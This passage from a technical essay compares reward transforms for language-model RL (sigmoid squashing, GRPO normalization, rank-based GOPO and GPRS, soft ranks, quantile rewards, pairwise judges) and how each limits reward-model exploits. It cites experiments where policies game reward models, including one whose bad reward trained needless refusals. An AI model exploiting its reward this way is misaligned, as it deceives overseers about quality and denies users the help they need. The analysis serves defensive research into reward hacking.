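The constant defaults to 0.000001 in verl, an open reinforcement learning library, according to ByteDance's *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.core_algos* as of July 2026. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* gives the same default for the Trinity-RFT library. The sigmoids in the table have a standard deviation about 400 times as large, so this constant reduces their advantages by only 0.2 per cent. It would halve them if the leads reached about 12. A constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages by a fifth at a lead of 6, so the value in a team's own library is worth checking.

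Filters for uninformative groups can also miss saturated groups. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a normalization function that skips samples with a standard deviation of zero, but a saturated group has a small, nonzero standard deviation. Trinity-RFT has an optional standard deviation threshold that a team could set high enough to drop such groups.

Rounding can distort the z-scores sooner than the constant does. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. If a training script computes the sigmoids in that format, the two lower scores in the table round to 0.996 and the two higher ones to 1, so the z-scores become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Computing the sigmoids in 32-bit precision avoids this.

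### One exploit among honest responses

Squashing does change the update when only some of the group's scores are on the flat part of the curve. The next table applies the sigmoid to the earlier group of eight, with a reference score of 1.6.

| Raw score | Sigmoid | Z-score of raw | Z-score of sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.354 | −0.77 | −1.11 |
| 1.2 | 0.401 | −0.63 | −0.86 |
| 1.4 | 0.450 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
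| 1.6 | 0.500 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 1.8 | 0.550 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| 2.0 | 0.599 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.646 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 6.0 | 0.988 | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Squashing lowers the exploit's advantage only from 2.56 to 2.30. It changes the honest responses' advantages more, raising the runner-up's from 0.03 to 0.46 and moving that of the response that scored 2.0 from slightly negative to positive. The exploit's share of the positive weight drops from 99 to 78 per cent. Rescaling preserves this improvement because squashing changes the relative spacing of the rewards as well as their overall size.

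Squashing helps less as the exploit spreads. If four of the eight responses are exploits that score 6.0 and the other four score 1.6, the z-scores are 1 and −1 with or without the sigmoid. Once all eight are exploits, the group behaves like the four saturated responses above, and rescaling gives small differences between exploits full weight.

The exploit's advantage could barely grow even on the raw scale, because z-scores are already bounded. In a group of G responses, the z-scores sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one z-score equals a, the other G − 1 must sum to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). So a can't exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for a group of 64. Raising the exploit's score from 6 to 60 would raise its z-score only from 2.56 to 2.65. In libraries that use the sample standard deviation, such as verl, the limit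 for a group of eight is slightly lower, at 2.47.

This bound already gives some of the protection that a squashing function is meant to provide. The heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe depends on a very rare response with an enormous score. Under GRPO, that response's advantage can't exceed the square root of G − 1, however high it scores, but it can still come close to that limit in every group where the response appears.

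With two responses per group (G = 2), the z-scores are 1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. Vojnovic and Yun show that the objective then rewards the policy for winning pairwise comparisons, as in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on preferences between responses instead of scores. The raw score, the sigmoid, the log-sigmoid and the rank all give the same update, unless rounding creates a tie or the spread is so small that the constant matters. Differences between these transforms in an experiment at G = 2 are therefore only noise. At G = 3, the transform can change only how close the middle response lies to the other two.

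### Why the KL penalty no longer stops the policy

A bounded reward restrains the policy only in combination with the KL penalty, and GRPO rescales the reward but not the penalty.

Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ has the same effect as keeping the reward and multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ. With β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when they wrote, the saturated group's standard deviation of 0.0004 gives an effective coefficient of about 0.00002. The KL penalty therefore weakens at the same rate as the squashed reward flattens, so the limits a bounded reward puts on the optimal policy no longer hold.

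They also describe the policies at which GRPO would stop changing, leaving the clip out of the analysis:

probability of y = starting probability of y / (1 − expected advantage of y / β)

Under the formula, every response that the policy still produces must have an expected advantage below β. At β = 0.04, training continues until no response is expected to score 0.04 or more standard deviations above the average reward, however large or small the standard deviation is.

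Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which score 4 and 8 points above the reference and are equally likely at the start. Under PAR's sigmoid, their rewards differ by 0.018. With β = 0.04, the standard objective raises the probability of the higher-scoring response from 50 to about 61 per cent. For GRPO with large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives 99.96 per cent. The formula depends on the starting probability, β and which response scores higher, but not on the size of the difference, so the raw scores would give 99.96 per cent too. A real run may stop well short of that value, but it moves towards it with or without the sigmoid.

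Vojnovic and Yun show that without division by the group's standard deviation, the reward term is that of the standard objective multiplied by 1 − 1/G. In this example, mean-centred advantages would give the higher-scoring response a probability of about 61 per cent in large groups, even with GRPO's own form of the KL penalty.

### PAR in GRPO runs

Fu and colleagues tested PAR under GRPO on four base models. They used z-score advantages, groups of five responses and about 43,000 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-5-nano compared the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on 256 test prompts.

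PAR made the clearest difference on Llama3.1-8B, where the evaluation win rate ended near 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it, although the raw score and win rate diverged in both runs. On Gemma2-9B, both runs lost win rate late in training while their rewards rose. On Gemma2-2B, both were stable apart from a mild divergence near the end. Qwen3-4B-Base improved throughout and finished at 0.81 with PAR and 0.84 without it. With 256 prompts, the sampling error on that difference is about 3 or 4 points, so the result is best treated as a tie. The 10-point gap on Llama is more than twice its sampling error, but it comes from a single model.

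PAR made a much larger difference in algorithms with a critic. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on the raw score, the win rate fell to zero with both PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO without the clip. PAR prevented both collapses. They conclude that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable, which fits its smaller effect in GRPO.

The raw scores support this explanation, because in the collapsed runs they eventually fell along with the win rate. A policy that was exploiting the reward model would have kept its raw score high, so at that stage training had probably broken down. None of the GRPO runs collapsed this way. However, A2C on Llama3.1-8B, which also has a critic, stayed stable without PAR.

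GRPO's rescaling would also explain why PAR does so little there, but Fu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the cause is rescaling or the lack of a critic. Their PPO code also normalizes advantages, across the whole batch, but only after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. Normalizing enlarges the saturated reward and the penalty together, so the penalty keeps its relative weight. The learning rates also differed, with GRPO's ten times as high as PPO's on Llama. A GRPO run with PAR that centres advantages on the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would help distinguish the two explanations. If the critic accounts for most of PAR's benefit, dropping the division should change little, but if rescaling is the obstacle, PAR should work better.

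### An extreme reward gives the opposite result

The division can also reduce exploitation when the rewards are very large. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on a deliberately bad reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else got −1, with a deduction for length. The reward did not depend on whether the question was harmless. A much larger model then judged how many of the trained policy's responses were exploits, such as needless refusals.

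Across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the judge counted 48 to 53 per cent of responses as exploits after GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent after RLOO. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a modified clip and loss, the share fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 at 4 billion and 45.5 at 8 billion, where it was slightly lower than GRPO's. Yao and colleagues attribute this improvement to DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think let larger models stay diverse. That explanation is uncertain because their listed settings include only a single clip range of 0.2.

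Their explanation for GRPO is that normalization shrinks the extreme reward, while RLOO does not rescale it. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. The group's standard deviation is about 2, so by Vojnovic and Yun's argument, dividing by it also roughly doubles the effective KL coefficient.

Some of GRPO's advantage may only reflect slower training. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and every run lasted two epochs. The runs also differed in where they applied the KL penalty. Only RLOO used the kl_in_reward setting, which, according to SWIFT's *REINFORCE++*, subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the division.

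Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO and advise against RLOO when a reward may be unreliable, but their advice does not apply to a squashed reward. In their experiment, GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrank an extreme reward. With PAR, the same division enlarges a reward that was meant to be small. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages.

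### Choosing a normalizer for a bounded reward

Training libraries let a team divide by the group's standard deviation, divide by the whole batch's standard deviation after subtracting each group's mean, or not divide at all. The table shows the advantage of the best response in two squashed groups, one made up of the seven honest responses from the earlier example and the other of the four saturated responses.

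| Divide by | Honest group | Saturated group, batch of both | Saturated group, batch all saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Batch standard deviation | 1.87 | 0.007 | 1.25 |
| Nothing (mean-centred) | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

A bounded reward works best with mean-centred or leave-one-out advantages, because only these preserve saturation in every case. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic and on Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, because Fu and colleagues did not run GRPO without dividing by the group standard deviation.

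Dividing by the batch standard deviation is a reasonable compromise while some prompts are saturated and others are not. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* attributes this option to research that found it more robust. The compromise fails once most of the batch has saturated, when a team most needs the bound.

The KL coefficient should not be zero in either case. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so if all the advantages shrink together and nothing else contributes to the gradient, the steps gradually return to roughly their former size. A KL penalty contributes to the same gradient but does not shrink with the rewards, so it can hold the policy back as the rewards saturate.

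Hugging Face warn that without the division, the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the rewards and on which prompts are in the batch. This is less of a problem with a reward between 0 and 1 than with an unbounded score, but the team still has to retune. In the honest group, the mean-centred advantages are about a tenth of the z-scores, so leaving the KL coefficient in the loss unchanged gives the KL penalty about ten times as much weight relative to the reward. The team can lower the coefficient or multiply the rewards by a fixed number.

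The more serious loss is on hard prompts. If every response to a prompt trails the reference by about 6 points, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the mean-centred advantages are close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the group standard deviation would have restored this signal, but also the unwanted one. The log-sigmoid can keep the signal without the division, although one response with a very low score can then dominate a mean-centred group.

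Another option is to keep the division and raise the constant in the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the best response in the honest group would still get an advantage of 0.74, while the best in the saturated group would get 0.005. This would weaken the update only where the rewards are close together, but it would affect hard prompts in the same way as dropping the division.

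## Replacing scores with ranks

Squashing leaves small differences between rewards on the flat part of the curve, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges them again, which undoes much of the squashing. A rank transform has no flat part because it keeps only the order of the responses in a group. The gaps between their rewards are therefore fixed in advance, and no single score can widen them.

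### Group Ordinal Policy Optimization

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's clip and KL penalty but compute the advantages from ranks. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), has three steps for each prompt:

1. Sample G responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Sort them by score, so that the best has rank 1 and the worst has rank G.
3. Give the best an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly in between.

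advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

In a group of eight, responses with adjacent ranks are always 0.57 apart. The table applies the formula to the earlier group where the exploit scored 6.0, and shows what GRPO would compute with the ranks as rewards.

| Raw score | Z-score of raw | Z-score of rank | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.77 | −1.53 | −2.00 |
| 1.2 | −0.63 | −1.09 | −1.43 |
| 1.4 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.86 |
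| 1.6 | −0.37 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| 1.8 | −0.23 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 2.2 | 0.03 | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| 6.0 | 2.56 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

GOPO's advantages are the z-scored ranks times 1.31. The factor doesn't change the advantages' proportions within the group, but it makes the reward term larger relative to the KL penalty, which complicates any comparison with GRPO.

The formula needs a strict order, but Choi and colleagues do not discuss ties. Sorting routines typically break ties by position in the batch, so two responses with the same score can get different advantages. Ties are common if the reward model outputs bfloat16 numbers, because those between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. The usual remedy is to give tied responses the average of the ranks they occupy, which correctly makes every advantage zero when all eight scores are equal.

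Averaging tied ranks works better with GOPO's fixed spacing than with z-scoring. If seven responses in a group of eight tie and an exploit scores higher, GOPO gives the exploit 2 and the others −0.29. Z-scoring the averaged ranks gives the exploit 2.65, the largest z-score possible in a group that size, so ranking no longer limits the exploit's influence as intended.

### What an outlier loses

In GRPO, one extreme score can distort the other responses' advantages, a weakness that *STAR-GRPO* (2026) also describes. Ranks prevent this. The response that scored 2.0 gets the same positive advantage whether the exploit scores 2.3 or 60. The exploit's share of the positive weight falls from 99 per cent to 44 per cent with ranks, and to 78 per cent with the sigmoid.

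The protection grows with group size. With an even number G of responses and no ties, the top response gets 4(G − 1)/G² of the positive weight. This share is 75 per cent in a group of four, 23 per cent in a group of 16 and 6 per cent in a group of 64. In a group of two it is 100 per cent, and ranking changes nothing because GRPO's z-scores already depend only on which response scored higher.

The exploit still ranks first, and the policy still learns it. The exploit's advantage drops from 2.56 to 1.53 with z-scored ranks, but GOPO's larger scale raises it back to 2. Once the exploit is common, GOPO can reinforce it more strongly than GRPO. If four of the eight responses are exploits with equal scores, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1.00, while GOPO with averaged ties gives each 1.14. If their scores differ slightly, GOPO gives them advantages from 0.29 to 2.00, so the policy learns to prefer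 whichever exploit the reward model scores highest.

### Near-ties

Ranks also don't show when two responses are about equally good. A group scored 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.003 gets GOPO advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and so does a group scored 0, 2, 4 and 6. In the first group, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the top response a 50.1 per cent chance of beating the bottom one, so the order is close to random, yet the responses get the same advantages as they would in a clear ranking.

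GRPO has the same problem when the whole group is nearly tied, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation also turns those four scores into full-size advantages. The methods differ when only part of a group is nearly tied. Suppose one response scores 0, another scores 4, and six score between 1.998 and 2.003. GRPO gives all six an advantage within 0.003 of zero, while GOPO spreads them from −1.43 to 1.43.

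Random errors in such near-ties mostly average out over many prompts and only make training noisier. A consistent bias is more worrying. If the reward model adds 0.01 to any response that ends with a compliment, that can lift a response from the bottom of the cluster of six to the top. The response gains about 0.01 from this in GRPO and 2.86 in GOPO. Ranks can therefore strongly reinforce a bias that would be too small to matter on the raw scale.

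Choi and colleagues amplify small differences on purpose. They argue that a reward model trained on pairs is more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is, and they contrast GOPO with methods that filter out prompts whose scores barely vary. The argument is sound for large gaps, such as the exploit's lead of 3.8. It is weaker for small ones, because the training loss fits the size of the gap as well as its sign, so the size reflects the model's estimate of how likely the order is to be right. Fu and colleagues found this estimate fairly accurate on average up to a probability of 0.8 and unreliable beyond that. Their finding suggests keeping the sizes of small gaps and discarding only those of large ones, but ranks discard both.

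*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that any ranking inversion within a group gives GRPO misleading gradients. But with z-scores, the harm from swapping two responses is proportional to the gap between their scores, so inverting a near-tie does almost no harm. Replacing scores with ranks makes every swap of neighbours equally harmful.

### Ranks and best-of-n are unchanged by increasing transforms

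A strictly increasing function preserves the order of scores, so it leaves every rank in a group unchanged. Subtracting a reference score, min-max scaling, the sigmoid, the log-sigmoid and PAR with any number of references are all increasing in the raw score. Applying one of them before ranking has no effect, except that rounding may create ties where the curve is nearly flat. If PAR followed by ranking is reported to beat ranking alone, the difference is noise or comes from some other change.

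The same holds for best-of-n selection, where a system samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, restate a formula that shows what the selection depends on. If q is the share of the policy's responses that score below response y, then, ignoring ties:

probability that best-of-n returns y = n × probability of y × q^(n − 1)

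The score enters only through q, and increasing transforms don't change q. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 per cent of samples and always scores highest. Best-of-64 then returns it for 47 per cent of prompts, whether the scores are raw, squashed or ranked.

Best-of-n selection can be used to check a reward model before any training, and it takes little compute. If it picks bad responses, the scores are in the wrong order, and no increasing transform will correct that, because it can only change how strongly training responds to the order.

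The invariance holds for a single score, but if a team adds a length penalty or a second reward after the transform, the transform can change the order of the totals. The log-sigmoid can do this when a team uses it to combine helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a listwise reward model that ranks a group's responses directly instead of sorting their scores. They report consistent improvements over standard group-based methods. Such a model could rank the exploit lower than the old scores did, whereas sorting those scores leaves it in the same position.

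### Soft ranks

A soft rank lies between a rank and a raw score. It replaces the yes-or-no comparison of two scores with a sigmoid and averages over the other members of the group:

soft rank of i = average over j ≠ i of sigmoid((r_i − r_j) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how large a score gap must be to count as a clear win. At τ = 1, the soft rank is the expected share of other responses in the group that response i beats under the reward model.

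As τ approaches zero, each sigmoid becomes 1 if r_i is the higher score, 0 if it is the lower and 0.5 if the two are equal. The soft rank is then the share of groupmates that i outscores, with ties counted as half. Without ties, this share is (G − rank)/(G − 1), and multiplying it by 4 and subtracting 2 gives GOPO's advantage. A win rate computed by comparing scalar scores within the group is therefore a rescaled rank.

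When τ is large, every input to the sigmoid is close to zero, where sigmoid(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The differences r_i − r_j over the whole group add up to G × (r_i − group mean), which gives:

soft rank of i ≈ 1/2 + G × (r_i − group mean) / (4τ(G − 1))

This is a linear function of the raw score, so z-scoring it gives GRPO's ordinary advantages. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives the leave-one-out advantage scaled by 1/(4τ).

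The next table shows z-scored soft ranks for two groups of eight responses, the one with the exploit and the one with six near-ties. The last column gives the advantage of the highest-scoring response among the six near-ties.

| Reward | Exploit | Runner-up | Exploit's share of positive weight | Best of the six near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (τ near 0) | 1.53 | 1.09 | 44% | 1.09 |
| Soft rank, τ = 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 48% | 0.01 |
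| Soft rank, τ = 1 | 2.38 | 0.35 | 83% | 0.003 |
| Raw score (τ very large) | 2.56 | 0.03 | 99% | 0.003 |

At τ = 0.2, the soft rank keeps nearly all of the protection against the outlier and removes nearly all of the amplification of near-ties. This value suits the example because the honest responses' scores are 0.2 apart. It would be too large for a reward model whose honest scores differ by 0.02, and too small for one whose scores differ by 5. A reasonable starting point for τ is about half the typical standard deviation of scores within a group. The seven honest responses have a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives τ = 0.2.

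Z-scoring would stretch the soft ranks of a nearly tied group back to full size. Subtracting 1/2 from each soft rank and multiplying by 4 avoids this and keeps GOPO's scale. With τ = 0.2, the four responses scored 2.000 to 2.003 then get advantages within about 0.01 of zero instead of ranging from −2 to 2. These recommendations rest on arithmetic, since Choi and colleagues tested only hard ranks.

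### Is GOPO better, or only faster?

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, open-ended chat and following instructions. Two open reward models scored the responses. For the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at the same training step. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the majority determined the overall winner.

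GOPO's win rates over GRPO ranged from 0.46 to 0.62, and most were between 0.50 and 0.60. Each win rate is an average over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Base model | Summarising | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.53 |

GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation score (the average raw score on held-out prompts) in about half the steps. It achieved higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks whether a response follows explicit instructions.

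These results support a claim of faster training but provide little evidence about exploitation. The raw score rose faster under GOPO than under GRPO, whereas one would expect a transform that restrains the pursuit of raw score to slow its rise. GPT-5 compared the two trained policies only with each other, so both could be worse than the starting model even with a win rate of 0.55.

The most informative comparison matches the policies by raw score instead of by training step. In five settings, Choi and colleagues compared GRPO's final policy with the GOPO checkpoint that had the same validation score. The GOPO checkpoint won between 50 and 53 per cent of the time. A given raw score therefore corresponded to about the same quality under both methods, which suggests that GOPO makes the same improvements in fewer steps.

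There are mixed signs of this in the checkpoints too. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise, GOPO's average win rate fell from 0.57 over the first three checkpoints to 0.50 over the last three, so GRPO may have caught up. But GOPO kept its lead in summarising to the end with the 8-billion-parameter model, and its lead in chat grew with the 4-billion-parameter model.

GOPO's larger advantages may explain part of its speed. The mean squared advantage is 1 in a GRPO group and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) in a GOPO group. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected squared noise in the gradient grows by the same factor, assuming that the responses contribute uncorrelated noise of equal size. For a group of eight the factor is 1.71, whose square root is the 1.31 found earlier. For a group of two it is 4, because GOPO's advantages are then exactly twice GRPO's.

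With plain gradient descent, multiplying every advantage by 1.31 makes the part of each step that comes from the reward 1.31 times as long. The KL divergence between successive policies grows roughly with the square of the step, so it would be about 1.71 times as large. Choi and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model rose faster under GOPO, which they attribute to larger gradients.

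The optimizer complicates this account. If Choi and colleagues used Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, the factor of 1.31 would mainly have the effect of reducing the KL coefficient by about a quarter. They do not say which optimizer they used. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues identify interactions with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, as a property shared by all the group-based methods they analyse.

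Scale can matter on its own in related methods. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reweights advantages by prompt difficulty, and multiplying that reweighting by a global factor of 1.3 or 1.5 gave the best results on five mathematics benchmarks. This only hints that a multiplier near 1.31 can help by itself, because those tasks have checkable answers and the factor acts on a different quantity.

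Two simple controls would settle much of the question. The first is to multiply GRPO's z-scores by 1.31 (or divide GOPO's advantages by it) and repeat the comparison. The second is to plot win rate over the starting model against KL divergence. Choi and colleagues use a KL budget to decide when to stop training the larger models, but they measure KL on GOPO's policy and compare GRPO at the same step, when GRPO's policy has moved less. If GOPO still wins at equal KL divergence, ranking itself helps.

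### Group Preference Reward Shaping

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also use ranks in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, but their advantages are much smaller. Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS) sets a response's reward to the fraction of the group, including itself, whose scores it equals or exceeds. It then subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. GPRS belongs at the small-τ end of the soft-rank scale, next to GOPO, because each comparison has a yes-or-no result.

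The two methods treat ties differently from averaged ranks. In GPRS a tie counts as a full win for both responses, which matters when rewards take only two values, as in mathematics. If one answer in eight is correct, it receives a reward 1/8 higher than the wrong answers do, but if seven are correct, the difference is 7/8. If a tie counted as half a win, the difference would be 1/2 in both cases. Counting ties as full wins therefore makes GPRS learn less from a rare correct answer. Even so, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.4 per cent, about the same as GRPO's 47.0.

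For preference tasks, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B with groups of four responses. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' outputs with those of the supervised model from which training started. REINFORCE++, the other baseline, normalises rewards without a critic.

| Task and model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising, Llama3-8B | 51.1 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
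| Summarising, Pythia-2.8B | 65.6 | 57.6 | 66.5 |
| Dialogue, Llama3-8B | 65.4 | 55.1 | 65.7 |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 64.3 |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in every row, although REINFORCE++ came within a point of GPRS in two rows. GPRS also gave steadier win rates than either baseline with reward models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On dialogue with Llama3-8B, Zhu and colleagues report that both baselines sharply raised the raw score while producing overlong, repetitive responses, and that GPRS did not. When a user asked for the best time to visit Hawaii, the GRPO policy explained how shops process card payments.

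This is better evidence against exploitation than GOPO's, because it compares each policy with the starting model and also reports length and raw score. But the KL penalty could explain the result. In a group of four without ties, GPRS's advantages are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375, with a standard deviation of 0.28, while GRPO's always have a standard deviation of 1. Zhu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for every method, so relative to the reward, the penalty weighed about 3.6 times as much in GPRS as in GRPO. A GRPO run with a coefficient of 0.18 would be a fairer baseline.

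The scale of the advantages may explain both sets of results. Both methods rank the responses in the same way, but GOPO enlarges the advantages while GPRS shrinks them. GOPO's raw score and KL divergence rise faster than GRPO's, whereas the policy trained with GPRS stays closer to sensible behaviour. Ranking itself can change little in a group of four, where the top response still has three-quarters of the positive weight.

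Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a very large group and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, each ideal update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. But the reward model determines which policy wins, so a policy that gets steadily better at exploiting the reward model also satisfies the theorem.

### Ranking against the starting model

A quantile reward also uses only the order of scores, but it compares each response with a stored set of responses from the starting model. The reward is the fraction of stored responses that score no higher than the new one. Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 responses per prompt before training, count ties as half, and use the quantile as the reward in PPO. With 100 samples, there is a 95 per cent probability that the estimated quantile is within about 0.14 of the true one for every possible score.

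*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses quantiles for a different reason, which is to avoid estimating a normalising constant Z from samples. Z appears in the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and is the average of exp(reward / β) over the starting model's responses. If Z is known, a team can train the policy by regression on stored responses, without generating new ones. But Z depends mostly on a few very high scores, which makes it hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

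With quantiles there is nothing to estimate. The starting model's responses have quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model, so:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

This formula also implies a tight limit on exploitation at the optimum. A response with the highest possible quantile, 1, has its probability multiplied by exp(1/β)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/β. The optimal policy can therefore make an exploit at most 10 times as common as it was when β = 0.1, and at most 200 times when β = 0.005. The general limit for rewards between 0 and 1, which applies to PAR, is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The limit is lower with ranks because an exploit's quantile can't be much higher than those of the best honest responses. If an exploit has a quantile of 1 and an honest response has 0.99, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours the exploit by a factor of only 1.1, even if their raw scores are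 4 points apart.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it can make a response at most n times as common. Matrenok and colleagues describe their optimal policy as approximating best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, or best-of-11 at β = 0.1. The limit doesn't make the ranking any more accurate, and an exploit that the starting model already produces in 10 per cent of its responses could still spread to all of them.

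Balashankar and colleagues tested quantile rewards on dialogue and summarising with a PaLM 2 model. They compared methods by win rate at a given KL divergence, which the GOPO experiments did not do. Quantile rewards did better than three competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and about as well on summarising. Their results were similar to GRPO's, and they don't require sampling a group during training. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data, so it may share some of the smaller one's errors. Balashankar and colleagues also report that the quantile step reduces reward hacking.

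Matrenok and colleagues compared their regression method with other offline methods. On AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 8B as the base model, their method had length-controlled win rates of 50.6 and 49.8 per cent on two training datasets. SimPO, the best of the other methods, scored 49.2 and 47.0 per cent. With Mistral 7B, the two methods performed about equally.

One of their side results is relevant to near-ties. Their reward model, ArmoRM, was designed to avoid favouring long responses, but DPO and SimPO, which use only the information about which response in a pair scored higher, still produced policies with a clear length bias. The quantile method and REBEL, which uses differences between raw scores, did not. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that reducing the scores to binary preferences reintroduces the bias. Since REBEL avoided it without quantiles, the benefit probably comes from keeping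 the size of the differences, which ranking within a group discards.

Using a fixed comparison set differs from using the current group mainly in what happens as the policy improves. Group ranks always run from first to last, so the incentive to score higher does not weaken. Quantiles against the starting model rise towards 1, and once every response beats the whole stored set, all responses get the same reward. GRPO's rescaling can undo the sigmoid's saturation, but it can't separate identical rewards. If no stored response scores above 6.0, the four saturated responses from the earlier example all have a quantile of exactly 1, and every advantage is zero.

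Just before that point, GRPO can magnify a small difference. If seven of eight responses have a quantile of 1 and the last has 0.99, z-scoring gives the last one an advantage of −2.65. Mean-centred advantages avoid this problem here too, because the last response would get only about −0.009.

Saturation makes ranks less able to distinguish between responses. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on responses from the starting model, results improved steadily as they stored more responses. When they trained on responses from a stronger model, one to three stored responses were nearly enough, because most of the training responses scored near or above the top of the stored set, where extra samples add little detail. As a policy improves during reinforcement learning, its responses also move into this range.

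A team can restore the resolution by replacing the stored set with samples from a newer policy. Each replacement lowers the quantiles again, so the policy can earn more reward by raising its raw score. Zhu and colleagues first define their reward by comparison with the previous step's policy, which amounts to replacing the set at every step. They then use the current group instead because it takes less compute. They also tried weighting the group's members to imitate samples from the starting model, which gave an average win rate of 65.4 per cent on dialogue, compared with 65.0 without the weights. They attribute the similarity to the KL penalty, which kept the policy near its starting point. The choice of comparison set should matter more in a long run with a weak penalty, because the policy moves further from that point.

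## Letting a judge compare the group members in pairs

A pairwise judge reads two responses side by side and picks the better one without using the reward model's scores. Unlike squashing or ranking those scores, this can place an exploit below the honest responses if the judge does not share the reward model's error. It usually takes more compute than scoring each response once.

### From verdicts to advantages

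For each prompt, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample G responses from the current policy.
2. Choose which pairs to compare.
3. Ask the judge which response in each pair is better, preferably once in each order, since many judges favour one position. If the two verdicts disagree, count the pair as a tie.
4. Set each response's reward to its within-group win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, counting a tie as half a win.
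5. Compute the advantages from the win rates, as with any other reward.

When the judge compares every pair and its verdicts fit a single order, the win rates in a group of eight are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. These are rescaled ranks, so the judge affects only which response gets which win rate. In the earlier group of eight, the exploit's advantage is 1.53 if the judge prefers it to every honest response, and −1.53 if the judge prefers every honest response to it.

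A judge that recognises the exploit only some of the time can still suppress it. The two responses in a comparison share one point, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5. An exploit therefore gets a negative advantage on average if it loses more than half of its comparisons with honest responses. For example, if it loses 60 per cent of them, a single exploit in a group of eight has an expected win rate of 0.40. With four exploits, which win half of their comparisons with each other, each has an expected win rate of 0.44, and with seven this rises to 0.49. Comparison is therefore most useful while exploits are still rare, and if all eight responses are exploits, the judge has no honest response to choose.

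### Choosing which pairs to compare

The table lists the main designs for a group of eight.

| Design | Judge calls | Calls in both orders | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | How much better the winner of each pair was |
| One group member as shared reference | 7 | 14 | The order of responses on the same side of the reference |
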